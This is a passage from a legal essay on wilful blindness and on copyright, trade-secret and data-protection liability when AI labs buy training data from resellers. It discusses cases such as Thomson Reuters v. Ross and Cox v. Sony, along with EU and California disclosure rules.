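Cedar is the clearest case, because its manager acted to keep the information away and the reseller can testify to it. His best defence is an innocent reason, perhaps that he wanted to keep the annotators' names off Cedar's servers. How much that would help depends on where the trial is held. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction last updated in August 2026, requires awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the truth. According to its commentary,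 the government need not prove that the defendant was trying to secure a defence against prosecution, though a judge may tell jurors that they can excuse a failure to investigate if the motive was something like personal safety. In 2009, a New York jury was told that it could find knowledge on the basis of deliberate avoidance only if the defendant avoided finding out because he wanted to be able to deny knowing.

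Suppose instead that Cedar had told every vendor years earlier, with no particular suspicion, never to send source lists. That policy would keep Cedar ignorant about all its purchases, yet it might never believe it highly probable that any one of them was stolen. Cedar would be like Kennedy's child with the package. The doctrine deals badly with a buyer that arranges its ignorance in advance. A duty to collect the list would work better against such a buyer than a more precise definition of knowledge.

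Proving wilful blindness helps a claimant only where proving knowledge would have been enough. After *Cox v. Sony*, it is doubtful whether knowledge is enough for some copyright claims against those who assist others' copying.

### Whose belief counts in a company

In the example, one manager at each lab held all the relevant facts. In a real company, those facts are usually divided among several people. American courts generally attribute to a company what an employee learns while doing his job. If Cedar's manager was wilfully blind, Cedar was too, even though the chief executive had never heard of the corpus.

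The test is harder to apply when no single employee knew enough. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the main authority for adding employees' knowledge together. American banks had to report every cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena.

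The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew in the course of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies routinely divide knowledge among departments and should not be able to plead innocence on the ground that nobody had combined it.

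The crime also required wilfulness, which the jury could not find merely by adding together what different employees knew. It had to find either that some employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew that a withdrawal was reportable and chose not to report it because McDonough was a good customer. Staff had speculated that he was a bookmaker. But the jury acquitted Murphy, another head teller and McDonough of the charges that reached it, and convicted only the bank.

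Later courts have been less willing to combine what different employees knew. *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (D.C. Circuit, 2010) concerned a consultancy, SAIC, that had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated material. SAIC had promised to be free of conflicts of interest, but it also worked for companies with a stake in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises those who knowingly submit false claims for public money. The trial judge told the jury to treat all employees' knowledge as one pool, and the jury found for the government and awarded almost $2 million, which the Act tripled.

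The court set that verdict aside because the trial judge's instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC knew of the conflicts even if no individual there knew of both contracts and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. It quoted another circuit's warning about proving guilt by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who may never have been in contact. But the Act's definition of knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the court said a claimant may try to prove either by showing that the company's structure prevented it from learning the facts.

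Courts in securities cases also have to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit Adopts a Middle Ground Formulation* (2014), a law firm's summary of a ruling on the pharmacy company Omnicare, quotes the court asking how high in the hierarchy the guilty person must be, and what he must have had to do with the false statement. The court decided to count the people who made the statement, those who helped prepare or approve it, and senior managers who ratified or tolerated it. Under this approach, if a lab wrongly told investors that all its training data was licensed, an engineer's private doubts would not make the statement fraudulent unless the engineer had helped make, prepare or approve it.

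Three people at one lab might each know part of the facts about the legal corpus. A vendor manager knows that the reseller refused to name its lawyers. An engineer on the data team has noticed that many answers use the citation style of one subscription service. A lawyer has read a letter from that service complaining that somebody is reselling its content. None of them has spoken to the others.

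Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten corpora of this kind is copied, so the odds of copying are one to nine. Suppose also that the refusal is four times as likely if this corpus is copied as it is if the corpus is genuine, the citation style five times as likely and the letter three times. Each employee knows only one of these facts, so the vendor manager should put the chance of copying at about 31 per cent, the engineer at 36 per cent and the lawyer at 25 per cent. Someone who knew all three, and could treat them as independent, would multiply the odds by sixty and reach 87 per cent. In this example, the lab has enough information to conclude that the corpus was probably copied, but nobody there thinks copying is likely.

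Under the instruction in *Bank of New England*, a prosecutor could argue that the lab knew all three facts. But *Global-Tech* requires a subjective belief, and combining facts known to three different people does not show that any of them held that belief. The D.C. Circuit would look at why the facts had stayed separate rather than add them together. If a director had forbidden engineers to discuss the origin of data with vendor managers because he feared what they would work out, his own state of mind might satisfy the test. If the facts stayed separate only because the teams used different software, the lab was careless rather than wilfully blind.

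Different people might also meet the two requirements. An engineer may be nearly certain that the answers are copied, while a manager who has never heard of the engineer's suspicion removes the source list to save storage. No single person then both believed the answers were copied and avoided confirming it. The manager in the earlier example, who told an engineer not to raise her warning with the reseller, is in a worse position because he had read the warning when he gave the order.

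A "reason to know" standard avoids much of this difficulty because it does not require anyone at the lab to have held the belief. A court would still have to decide whether facts known to three unconnected employees count as the lab's information.

### Buying through other people

Companies can also avoid learning the facts by letting somebody else do the buying. *USA v. Bourke* (2011), a Second Circuit appeal in the prosecution known as *United States v. Kozeny*, concerned Frederic Bourke, a handbag company's co-founder who had invested in a scheme to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company when the government privatised it. Viktor Kozeny ran the scheme, and his associates delivered millions of dollars to Azerbaijani officials. A jury convicted Bourke of lying to investigators and of conspiring to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American statute against bribing foreign officials.

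On appeal, Bourke argued that there was no basis for asking the jury to consider conscious avoidance, the New York courts' name for wilful blindness. The court found ample basis in the evidence. Bourke knew how common corruption was in Azerbaijan and that Kozeny was nicknamed the "Pirate of Prague". After his lawyers warned him that a link to corrupt payments could make investors liable, he and another investor arranged for separate American advisory companies to be set up, and he joined their boards instead of the board of Kozeny's company. That let him take part in the investment without learning what Kozeny's company was doing. On a recorded call in 1999, he asked what the others would do if somebody told them about a bribe over dinner, since they would then know about it.

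Prosecutors also called a lawyer who had examined the same investment for another firm, Texas Pacific Group. He had met Kozeny's Swiss lawyer, asked about the other shareholders and advised his client that there might be a bribery problem, and the firm did not invest. The court allowed this evidence because Bourke had access to the same Swiss lawyer, and the government could properly argue that Bourke ordered no similar checks because he was avoiding the answer. The trial judge had excluded evidence about a university that invested through a hedge fund, because the university's investment officer had never visited Azerbaijan or met the people involved.

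A competitor's checks could therefore become evidence against a lab. Suppose a fourth lab had asked the reseller for three lawyers' telephone numbers, found that none of them existed and refused to buy. A claimant could use that against Birch, which dealt with the same reseller and could have made the same calls. It would prove much less against a lab that bought the answers two resales later as part of a larger corpus.

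The government's main argument in *Bourke* was that Bourke actually knew about the bribes, because the Swiss lawyer testified to having explained the scheme to him on a walk in Baku. The jury did not have to say whether it had found actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The case is therefore better authority on what evidence a court will admit than on how little evidence would be enough.

A lab that sets up a separate company to buy its data, and keeps its own staff off that company's board, would be copying Bourke's arrangement. Separate companies have many ordinary uses, so the structure would count against the lab mainly if its emails showed that someone wanted to avoid confirming a suspicion. The intermediary's role also matters. Courts will often attribute to the lab what a purchasing agent learns while acting on its behalf, but a reseller trading on its own account is ordinarily just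 a seller, so the claimant has to prove what the lab itself believed.

### Whether wilful blindness is as bad as knowledge

Courts justify the doctrine by saying that a wilfully blind person is as culpable as one who knows. Scholars call this the equal culpability thesis, and many think it is true only in some cases.

Kennedy returned to the subject as the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*. He compared a lawyer who knowingly presents perjured testimony with one who avoids learning that his client is lying, and thought it far from obvious that the two are equally guilty. He added that blame matters less in patent law, whose purpose is to promote progress. The majority answered that it could not see why progress requires protecting people who encourage infringement and take deliberate steps to stay ignorant of it.

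Kennedy also argued that, regardless of who is more to blame, judges should not replace "knowing" in a statute with another state of mind, however wicked. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), base a similar objection on the principle of legality, which forbids punishment without a law that provides for it. On this view, the remedy for cases like Birch's is a statute that names wilful blindness or sets a lower standard. Kennedy thought that juries could convict most of the guilty without the doctrine, by inferring actual knowledge from suspicious conduct. The majority in *Jewell* had already replied in 1976 that some couriers really do lack positive knowledge, and that a jury could convict them only by misjudging their honesty or ignoring the law.

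Drafters of a new rule can easily meet the legality objection by writing the standard they want into the text. They still need to decide how severely to punish a buyer who did not know, and the moral question matters for that decision.

David Luban, a legal ethicist, argued in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) that the answer depends on why a person stays ignorant. He distinguished a fox, who arranges his ignorance so that he can do wrong and deny it later, from an ostrich, who is too weak to face an unpleasant truth. Pentalpha looks like a fox. Birch's manager might be either, and two people who had her suspicions and kept silent as she did could deserve quite different penalties.

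The philosopher Deborah Hellman has argued that some reasons for not looking are good. A lab that suspects a scraped collection contains images of child sexual abuse has a good reason to keep its staff from opening the files, because viewing them may itself be a crime. That reason excuses the lab for not looking, but not for training on the collection anyway.

The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch rejects both the courts' broad version of the equal culpability thesis and the narrower versions offered by Husak, Luban and Hellman. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), he bases his own version on a duty of reasonable investigation. In *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, a response to Sarch's later book, Webster describes Sarch's view as being that, other things being equal, a wilfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one if she is sufficiently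 culpable for breaching her duty to inform herself.

On Sarch's account, the buyer's obligations matter more than her motives. Birch's manager would be as culpable as someone who knew of the copying only if buyers of training data have a duty to look into its origin and she fell badly short of that duty. A single phone call to the reseller would have taken little effort, which counts against her. She would have some excuse if no lab in the industry made such calls and no rule required them. A statute listing the checks a data buyer must make would remove that excuse and make it easier to say how serious her failure was.

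## Copyright and trade-secret liability for data bought from others

A buyer's beliefs hardly affect whether it has infringed copyright, though they decide most wilful-blindness cases. A lab that loads a purchased corpus onto its servers makes a copy, and liability for that copying, called direct infringement, is strict. Of the three labs that bought the 50,000 legal questions, Alder believed the reseller's lie and Cedar refused the source list, but both copied the subscription service's answers and would need a defence such as fair use.

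### What the lab's state of mind changes

State of mind mainly affects the damages. In the United States, an owner who registered the copyright in time can ask for statutory damages instead of proving a loss. The judge or jury sets a sum for each work infringed, normally between $750 and $30,000. The sum can be as low as $200 if the infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing, and as high as $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Courts treat both wilful blindness and reckless disregard of the owner's rights as wilful. Birch's manager, who suspected copying and kept quiet, would therefore gain little here from the dispute over what *Global-Tech* meant by "deliberate actions".

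Suppose the subscription service registered its copyright in time and sues over the 25,000 answers that the scraper copied.

| Lab's state of mind | If the answers count as one work | If they count as 25,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | $200 to $30,000 | $5 million to $750 million |
| Ordinary | $750 to $30,000 | $18.75 million to $750 million |
| Wilful | $750 to $150,000 | $18.75 million to $3.75 billion |

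The number of works affects the damages more than the lab's state of mind does. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so the lab would argue that it copied from a single database. The service would reply that each answer has a value of its own, a test that some American courts apply and others reject. If the service won that argument, the minimum award would be ten times the $500,000 the lab paid for the corpus.

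A defendant cannot claim innocence to reduce its damages if the published copies it had access to carried a copyright notice. Whitney Harper, who had downloaded and shared 37 songs as a teenager, said she had thought file-sharing was like internet radio. Her files carried no notice, but in *Maverick Recording v. Harper* (2010) the Fifth Circuit held that the notices on CDs in the shops were enough. It raised her damages from $200 to $750 a song, which brought the total from $7,400 to $27,750. Justice Alito wanted the Supreme Court to hear her appeal because he doubted that a notice on a disc should count against somebody who saw only a digital file. Under the Fifth Circuit's view, a lab could lose the reduction even if an intermediary had stripped every notice from the corpus before selling it.

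Copyright law thus separates whether the buyer broke the rule from how much it should pay, while the criminal cases combine the two questions. A rule on hazardous data could also separate them, by imposing strict liability for the breach and basing the penalty on what the lab knew.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The leading case on purchased training data is *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025). Three computer-science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. To train it, Ross needed legal questions paired with good and bad answers. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw, a paid database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, recounts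 that Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which used a subcontractor, Morae Global. Together they produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained one legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase gave its lawyers a guide to writing the questions from Westlaw headnotes and instructed them not to simply copy and paste. A text-scraping bot that accessed Westlaw helped with the work, according to Knowing Machines' *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross received the judgement of Westlaw's editors about which passage answers which question, as well as much of their wording.

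Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Bibas left most of the issues to a jury in 2023, then changed his mind before the trial. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Ross pleaded that any infringement was innocent. Bibas answered that innocence limits only damages, and that the headnotes carried a copyright notice anyway.

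The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair.

Fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning on each. Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote, because it used them only in training and its product returned text from public opinions. The court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", since Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help researchers find law. Earlier cases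 had allowed programmers to copy code when they could not otherwise make programs work together, but the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying". Ross used the headnotes because that was quicker than writing its own questions from the ten million free opinions it had.

The largely factual nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross. Ross said it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which is consistent with the 21,787 that Thomson Reuters accused it of copying. The court replied that Ross had taken more than it needed and that each headnote is a complete work. The effect on the market counted heavily against Ross because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Bibas had also found harm to a potential market in data for training legal AI. He thought it irrelevant whether Thomson Reuters had ever used its data that way, and its refusal to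 sell to Ross did not change his view.

Ross's good faith had little bearing on the outcome, though the judges had plenty of evidence about it. A footnote in the appeal ruling describes how Ross tried to enter Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo practitioner, and another used a student account without revealing his employer. The court said that if good faith still matters in fair use, this conduct counted against Ross. Bibas had thought a jury might find that Ross acted in bad faith by going ahead through LegalEase after Westlaw refused it, but that this would not change the result. A buyer that knew nothing of the refusal would probably also have lost if it had used the same memos to build the same product.

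On appeal, Ross did not contest that the acts of LegalEase and Morae Global were attributable to it, so the Third Circuit did not decide when a supplier's copying counts as the buyer's. Another buyer may well contest attribution. LegalEase wrote its memos to order, but the reseller in the earlier example sold a finished product, so a lab that bought it could say it had no control over the scraper.

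That argument would seldom free the lab from all liability, because the lab makes copies too. The law firm Skadden (2023), summarising Bibas's first ruling, reports as undisputed that Ross hosted the memos on its servers, copied them into its machine-learning system, and processed and labelled them. If a memo contains a protected headnote, Ross itself made those copies of the headnote. The parties still disputed whether Ross knew that LegalEase was infringing, but that question arose in the separate claims that Ross was liable for LegalEase's infringement.

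Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appeal court harmed fair use and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect the wording of an idea if the two cannot be separated. Before the ruling, Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, had summarised briefs supporting Ross. Bibas had likened a headnote editor to a sculptor who decides which marble to cut away. Two of the lawyers replied that a judicial opinion is already highly sculpted, and that the editor merely extracts facts from it.

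This objection has some force, since Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language and to put accuracy first, which leaves them few choices. Bibas answered that a point of law can be put in many ways. He had also limited his ruling to headnotes whose wording differed from the opinion's.

Several of the briefs called Ross's use highly transformative, and its lawyer told the Third Circuit in June 2026 that the trial ruling brought into question "the core technology of the AI revolution". That was an exaggeration, because Ross's system generated no text and competed directly with the source of its data. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling's reasoning applies more widely. Much will depend on how courts describe a model's purpose.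 A lab that buys legal questions to improve a chatbot's legal research is closer to Ross than one that trains a general model on the open web.

### Hosts and sellers after Cox v. Sony

Contributory infringement is liability for helping someone else infringe, and it used to depend largely on what the helper knew. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an American internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers after being told repeatedly that their accounts were sharing pirated songs. A jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 a work. An appeals court upheld the finding of contributory infringement but ordered a new trial on damages.

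The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas wrote that a company is not liable merely because it offers a service to the public and knows that some people will use it to infringe. The company must intend that use, and a claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the company induced infringement or that its service was tailored to infringement. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had needlessly closed off other grounds of liability.

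After this ruling, proof of wilful blindness is not enough either. A site that hosts thousands of datasets uploaded by its users, and ignores complaints that some contain pirated books, now has a strong defence against a claim of contributory infringement. That defence could still fail, because Cox supplied only an internet connection, while a hosting site stores the files and may recommend them.

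American law also protects hosts from damages if they remove infringing material promptly when an owner complains and were not already aware of it. The Second Circuit held in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) that a host can lose this protection if it is wilfully blind to specific infringements. After *Cox*, however, a host that loses the protection is liable only if another rule makes it liable.

Sellers are more exposed to liability than hosts. A broker that assembles a corpus and delivers it to customers copies and distributes the works itself, so it infringes directly, whatever it knew. *Cox* would protect a broker only if it put buyers in touch with sellers and never handled the files, and it does not protect the lab for copies the lab makes itself. Copyright law now puts strong pressure on buyers and sellers and much less on hosting sites, although a few sites handle a large share of public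 datasets and could check them cheaply.

*Cox* also left vicarious liability unchanged. A business is vicariously liable if it could have stopped an infringement and profited directly from it, even if it didn't know about the infringement. A lab that closely supervises an annotation vendor is therefore more exposed to such a claim than one that leaves the vendor alone. This gives labs a reason to supervise less, which is a problem if the aim is to make them check their suppliers.

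### Acquisition and training as separate acts

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's training and on how it acquired its copies. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections, including Books3, and had later bought and scanned millions of printed books. Alsup held that training on books was fair use, as was scanning purchased books to replace the paper copies. But he held that fair use did not cover building a permanent central library from pirated copies, and that buying a copy later did not remove liability for the earlier piracy.

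Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. That was four times the ordinary statutory minimum, but the maximum for wilful infringement would have been about $72 billion. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's distinction.

The case leaves some doubt about a lab that buys from a reseller, because Anthropic took the books from pirate sites itself. A lab that paid for a corpus and believed the seller's warranty behaved better, but it still holds copies that no owner authorised, and paying a seller who had no right to license them does not give the lab a licence. The warranty may let the lab recover its losses from the seller if the seller can pay.

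In a pending suit, the accused supplier is NVIDIA, a chip-maker that also develops models. Van der Sar reports in *NVIDIA Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* that a group of authors filed an amended complaint in November 2026. They allege that NVIDIA downloaded books from Anna's Archive, LibGen and other pirate libraries through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users can upload pieces of a file to one another. They say NVIDIA's own code shows that the company limited uploading but did not prevent it.

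They also allege that NVIDIA shared pirated books with Adobe in a project to extract text from 250 million PDF pages, and that Adobe agreed in return to use NVIDIA's language models in some of its products. According to the complaint, NVIDIA also offered pirated books to the AI companies Cohere and Imbue. The authors allege "on information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge, that all three companies received their books. NVIDIA's response is due in December 2026.

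If the allegations are true, Adobe received pirated books from NVIDIA, one of the best-known companies in the industry, separately from any it got through SlimPajama. Adobe might have seen little reason to question such a supplier, but trusting NVIDIA would not be a defence to a claim over Adobe's own copies. The authors accuse NVIDIA both of distributing the books itself and of helping others to infringe, and *Cox* is relevant only to the second claim.

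### Trade secrets and reason to know

Trade-secret liability does depend on what the buyer knew or had reason to know. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company that acquires a secret is liable if it knew or had reason to know that somebody had obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of confidence. A European Union directive of the same year has a similar test, covering a recipient who "ought, under the circumstances, to have known".

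Suppose the 25,000 copied answers had been a law firm's confidential memos that a departing employee sold to the reseller. Cedar would be liable, and Birch very probably would be too, because its manager thought the answers were copied and the price was evidence that she was right. Nobody would need to decide whether her silence was a deliberate action. Alder's liability would depend on whether the forty invented lawyers would have satisfied a reasonable buyer.

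The American statute also covers use, and liability depends on what the user knew at the time of the use. A lab can therefore buy a secret innocently and become liable later. Vendors have been buying the messages and files of failed start-ups, and such an archive might include a customer's unreleased chip designs that the start-up had promised to keep confidential. If nothing in the sale suggested this, the lab might not be liable for buying the archive. Once the customer wrote to complain, the lab would have reason to know, and any further training on the designs could make it liable. It is much less clear whether running a model already trained on them would count as using the secret.

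A court can order the lab to stop using a secret and to pay for the owner's loss or the lab's gain. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition. The owner's difficulty is proving what the lab had reason to know, and a general policy of refusing source lists still gives a lab some protection.

### How far the taint follows the data

A model contains numerical weights rather than files of its training data, so a court may find that problems with the data do not carry over to the model. Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any had taken place in the United Kingdom. It kept its claim that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", which is unlawful under English law if the importer knows or has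 reason to believe that the article is infringing.

In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim. She accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. On her reasoning, a company could import a model even if it knew that the developer had trained it abroad on unlicensed pictures. A week later a Munich court also considered whether a model contained the protected work, and found that it did. That case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, concerned song lyrics that the model had memorised and could repeat on request.

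A copyright owner normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. The owner may be unable to show either if one model's filtered answers train a second model, and the second model's answers train a third. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts look at a model's ancestry instead. They borrow the "fruit of the poisonous tree" principle from American criminal procedure, under which prosecutors generally cannot use evidence that the police found through an illegal search.

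Their rule would work in three steps:

1. A court finds that a developer infringed copyright in training the original model, because it obtained the works unlawfully or its use of them was not fair.
2. The court presumes that any later model is tainted if its developer "principally derived" it from the original's outputs or distilled weights. This depends on how much of the training data came from the original model and how important that data was.
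3. The later developer can rebut the presumption by proving that its model has an independent and lawful lineage, or that it has rebuilt the model or verifiably removed what it learned from the tainted source.

A developer that failed at the third step could not lawfully sell the model or its outputs, even if no output resembled the owner's work. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the burden of proof should move to the later developer because it has the records.

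The legal scholar Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict rule of this kind in intellectual property would penalise valuable products that do not infringe. Mukherjee and Chang reply that their presumption is rebuttable and their remedies are graded. That softens the rule but does not fully answer Lemley. Copyright protects an author's expression and leaves ideas and facts free to use, yet the developer of a student model that retained only facts and skills from its teacher would still have to rebut the presumption.

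The first step could also take too long to be useful. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and won its appeal in 2026, five years after Ross shut down. A generative model might have several successors by the time a court ruled on it, and many such suits will settle before any ruling.

The proposal is weakest when labs buy data through intermediaries. A lab that bought distilled answers from a reseller with hundreds of proxy accounts may not know which model produced them, so it lacks the records that are supposed to justify putting the burden on it. The copyright owner has a similar problem, because it must first show that the lab derived its model from the tainted one. Buyers would have some incentive to demand lineage records before paying, but a reseller that kept none would protect its customers from the presumption. The rule would work only if another law first required suppliers to keep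 those records.

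## Rules that already require checks on data suppliers

Several laws in force in 2026 cover training data that labs get from others, but few require labs to investigate the supplier. The European Union and California require labs to publish summaries of their training data. Under China's standard, developers should not use purchased data if the seller can't document its source. The United States has detailed supplier checks for sensitive personal data, but they exist to keep the data away from hostile countries. Beyond these rules, a lab depends on its vendor's promises in the contract.

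### Disclosure in Europe and California

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Point (c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect owners' reservations of rights. Point (d) requires them to publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that enforcement would start on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to work out which of their models benefit. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed many duties for high-risk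 systems but expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Negligence here means carelessness over the copyright policy or the summary of training data. A lab that has a copyright policy and fills in the summary template properly does not breach Article 53 merely because a vendor deceived it.

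The template requires the least detail about private purchases. If a lab obtains a private dataset from a third party and the rights holders have not licensed it commercially, the lab must list the dataset only if it is publicly known; otherwise a general description is enough (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025, *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*). A lab that scrapes the web itself must list the top tenth of the domains it scraped, by volume. If Alder had scraped the 25,000 legal answers from the subscription service, the service's address might have appeared on its list. Since Alder bought them from a reseller, it can write something like "privately acquired legal questions". A lab that wants to keep a source hidden therefore has some reason to buy through an intermediary.

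*(The AI Office can check that a provider completed the template correctly, but it will not look for individual works.)*

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, if the system was released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The developer must post a high-level summary of the system's training data covering twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the data was collected. The statute sets no penalty, so lawyers expect the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

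Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will, and that the law was too vague about how much detail it required. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The law is vague enough that a developer can say "commercial data vendors" and plausibly claim to have identified its sources. California did not adopt a stronger bill, AB 412, which would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they trained on and to give owners a way to ask about them, according to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026).

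Both disclosure laws apply after a lab has bought its data, and the lab can comply with either without knowing where the data came from. For example, Cedar refused the reseller's source list but could still publish an accurate summary of what it knew.

### A duty that Europe dropped

The EU came close to requiring more. Article 53 does not specify what a copyright policy should contain, so the AI Office had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice that labs could sign to show compliance. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* and its later *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* describe how the experts weakened the provision on purchased data in each new version.

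| Version | What a lab would do about data it got from others |
|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Carry out copyright due diligence before signing a contract for a dataset. For private datasets, also make reasonable efforts to get the supplier's assurance that it complied with EU copyright law. |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to learn whether the supplier's crawlers obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may copy. |
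| Final text, July 2025 | No specific commitment. |

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whose copyright group Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) led, kept little of the commitment to check suppliers. A lab could look at the supplier's website or ask the supplier whether its scraper obeyed robots.txt. It had no duty to verify the answer or to examine individual works. Birch's manager could have met this commitment with one email, and the answer might not have helped her. A scraper can obey robots.txt and still break a subscription service's terms, and the question is irrelevant to a collection like Books3, which came from a pirate library.

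COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, took part in the drafting. In *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it reports that the chair cited criticism from every category of stakeholder as the reason the experts deleted the measure. Developers and rights holders presumably disliked the measure for opposite reasons. COMMUNIA itself had complained in March, in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025), that the third draft had narrowed the copyright policy too far.

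The final Code still commits its signatories not to break through paywalls and to exclude recognised piracy sites when they crawl the web. Those commitments also cover crawlers that others run on a lab's behalf, but not data that a lab buys after someone else has scraped it. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls this gap a "practical blind spot". The deletion removed the commitment to ask about purchased data, but EU copyright law still applies to that data, so the lab may be liable for what it bought.

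### Personal data that someone collected unlawfully

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), every company that decides how to use personal data needs its own legal basis for doing so, wherever it got the data. Article 14 also requires a company that obtained people's data from someone else to tell those people that it has their data and where the data came from. Companies are exempt from this duty where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and labs with very large datasets are likely to rely on that exemption.

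In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed the use of models trained on unlawfully collected data in Opinion 28/2024. MediaLaws' *Tainted Training Data and AI* describes the case most relevant to a supply chain, in which one company unlawfully trains a model that retains personal data and another company deploys it. Under the Opinion, the deployer must make "an appropriate assessment" of whether the developer processed the data lawfully. The assessment should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. Its depth depends on the risk to the people concerned, and a developer's own declaration of conformity under the AI Act is not conclusive.

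The Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to the use of a model if the model contains no personal data and its operation involves none, so the earlier breach does not affect the deployer. Regulators can take measures against the company that committed the breach, up to ordering it to erase the dataset or the model.

Austrian authorities had already disagreed about whether one company's unlawful sharing of data makes the next company's use of it unlawful. AZ Direct, an address publisher, was allowed to share names, addresses and dates of birth only for advertising. The credit agency CRIF obtained this data and used it to calculate credit scores. In March 2023 the Austrian regulator held that AZ Direct's unlawful transfer made anything CRIF did with the data unlawful too. The Federal Administrative Court rejected that reasoning on appeal. It found that each company had broken the law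 through its own conduct. AZ Direct had shared the data for the wrong purpose, and CRIF had no legal basis for using it.

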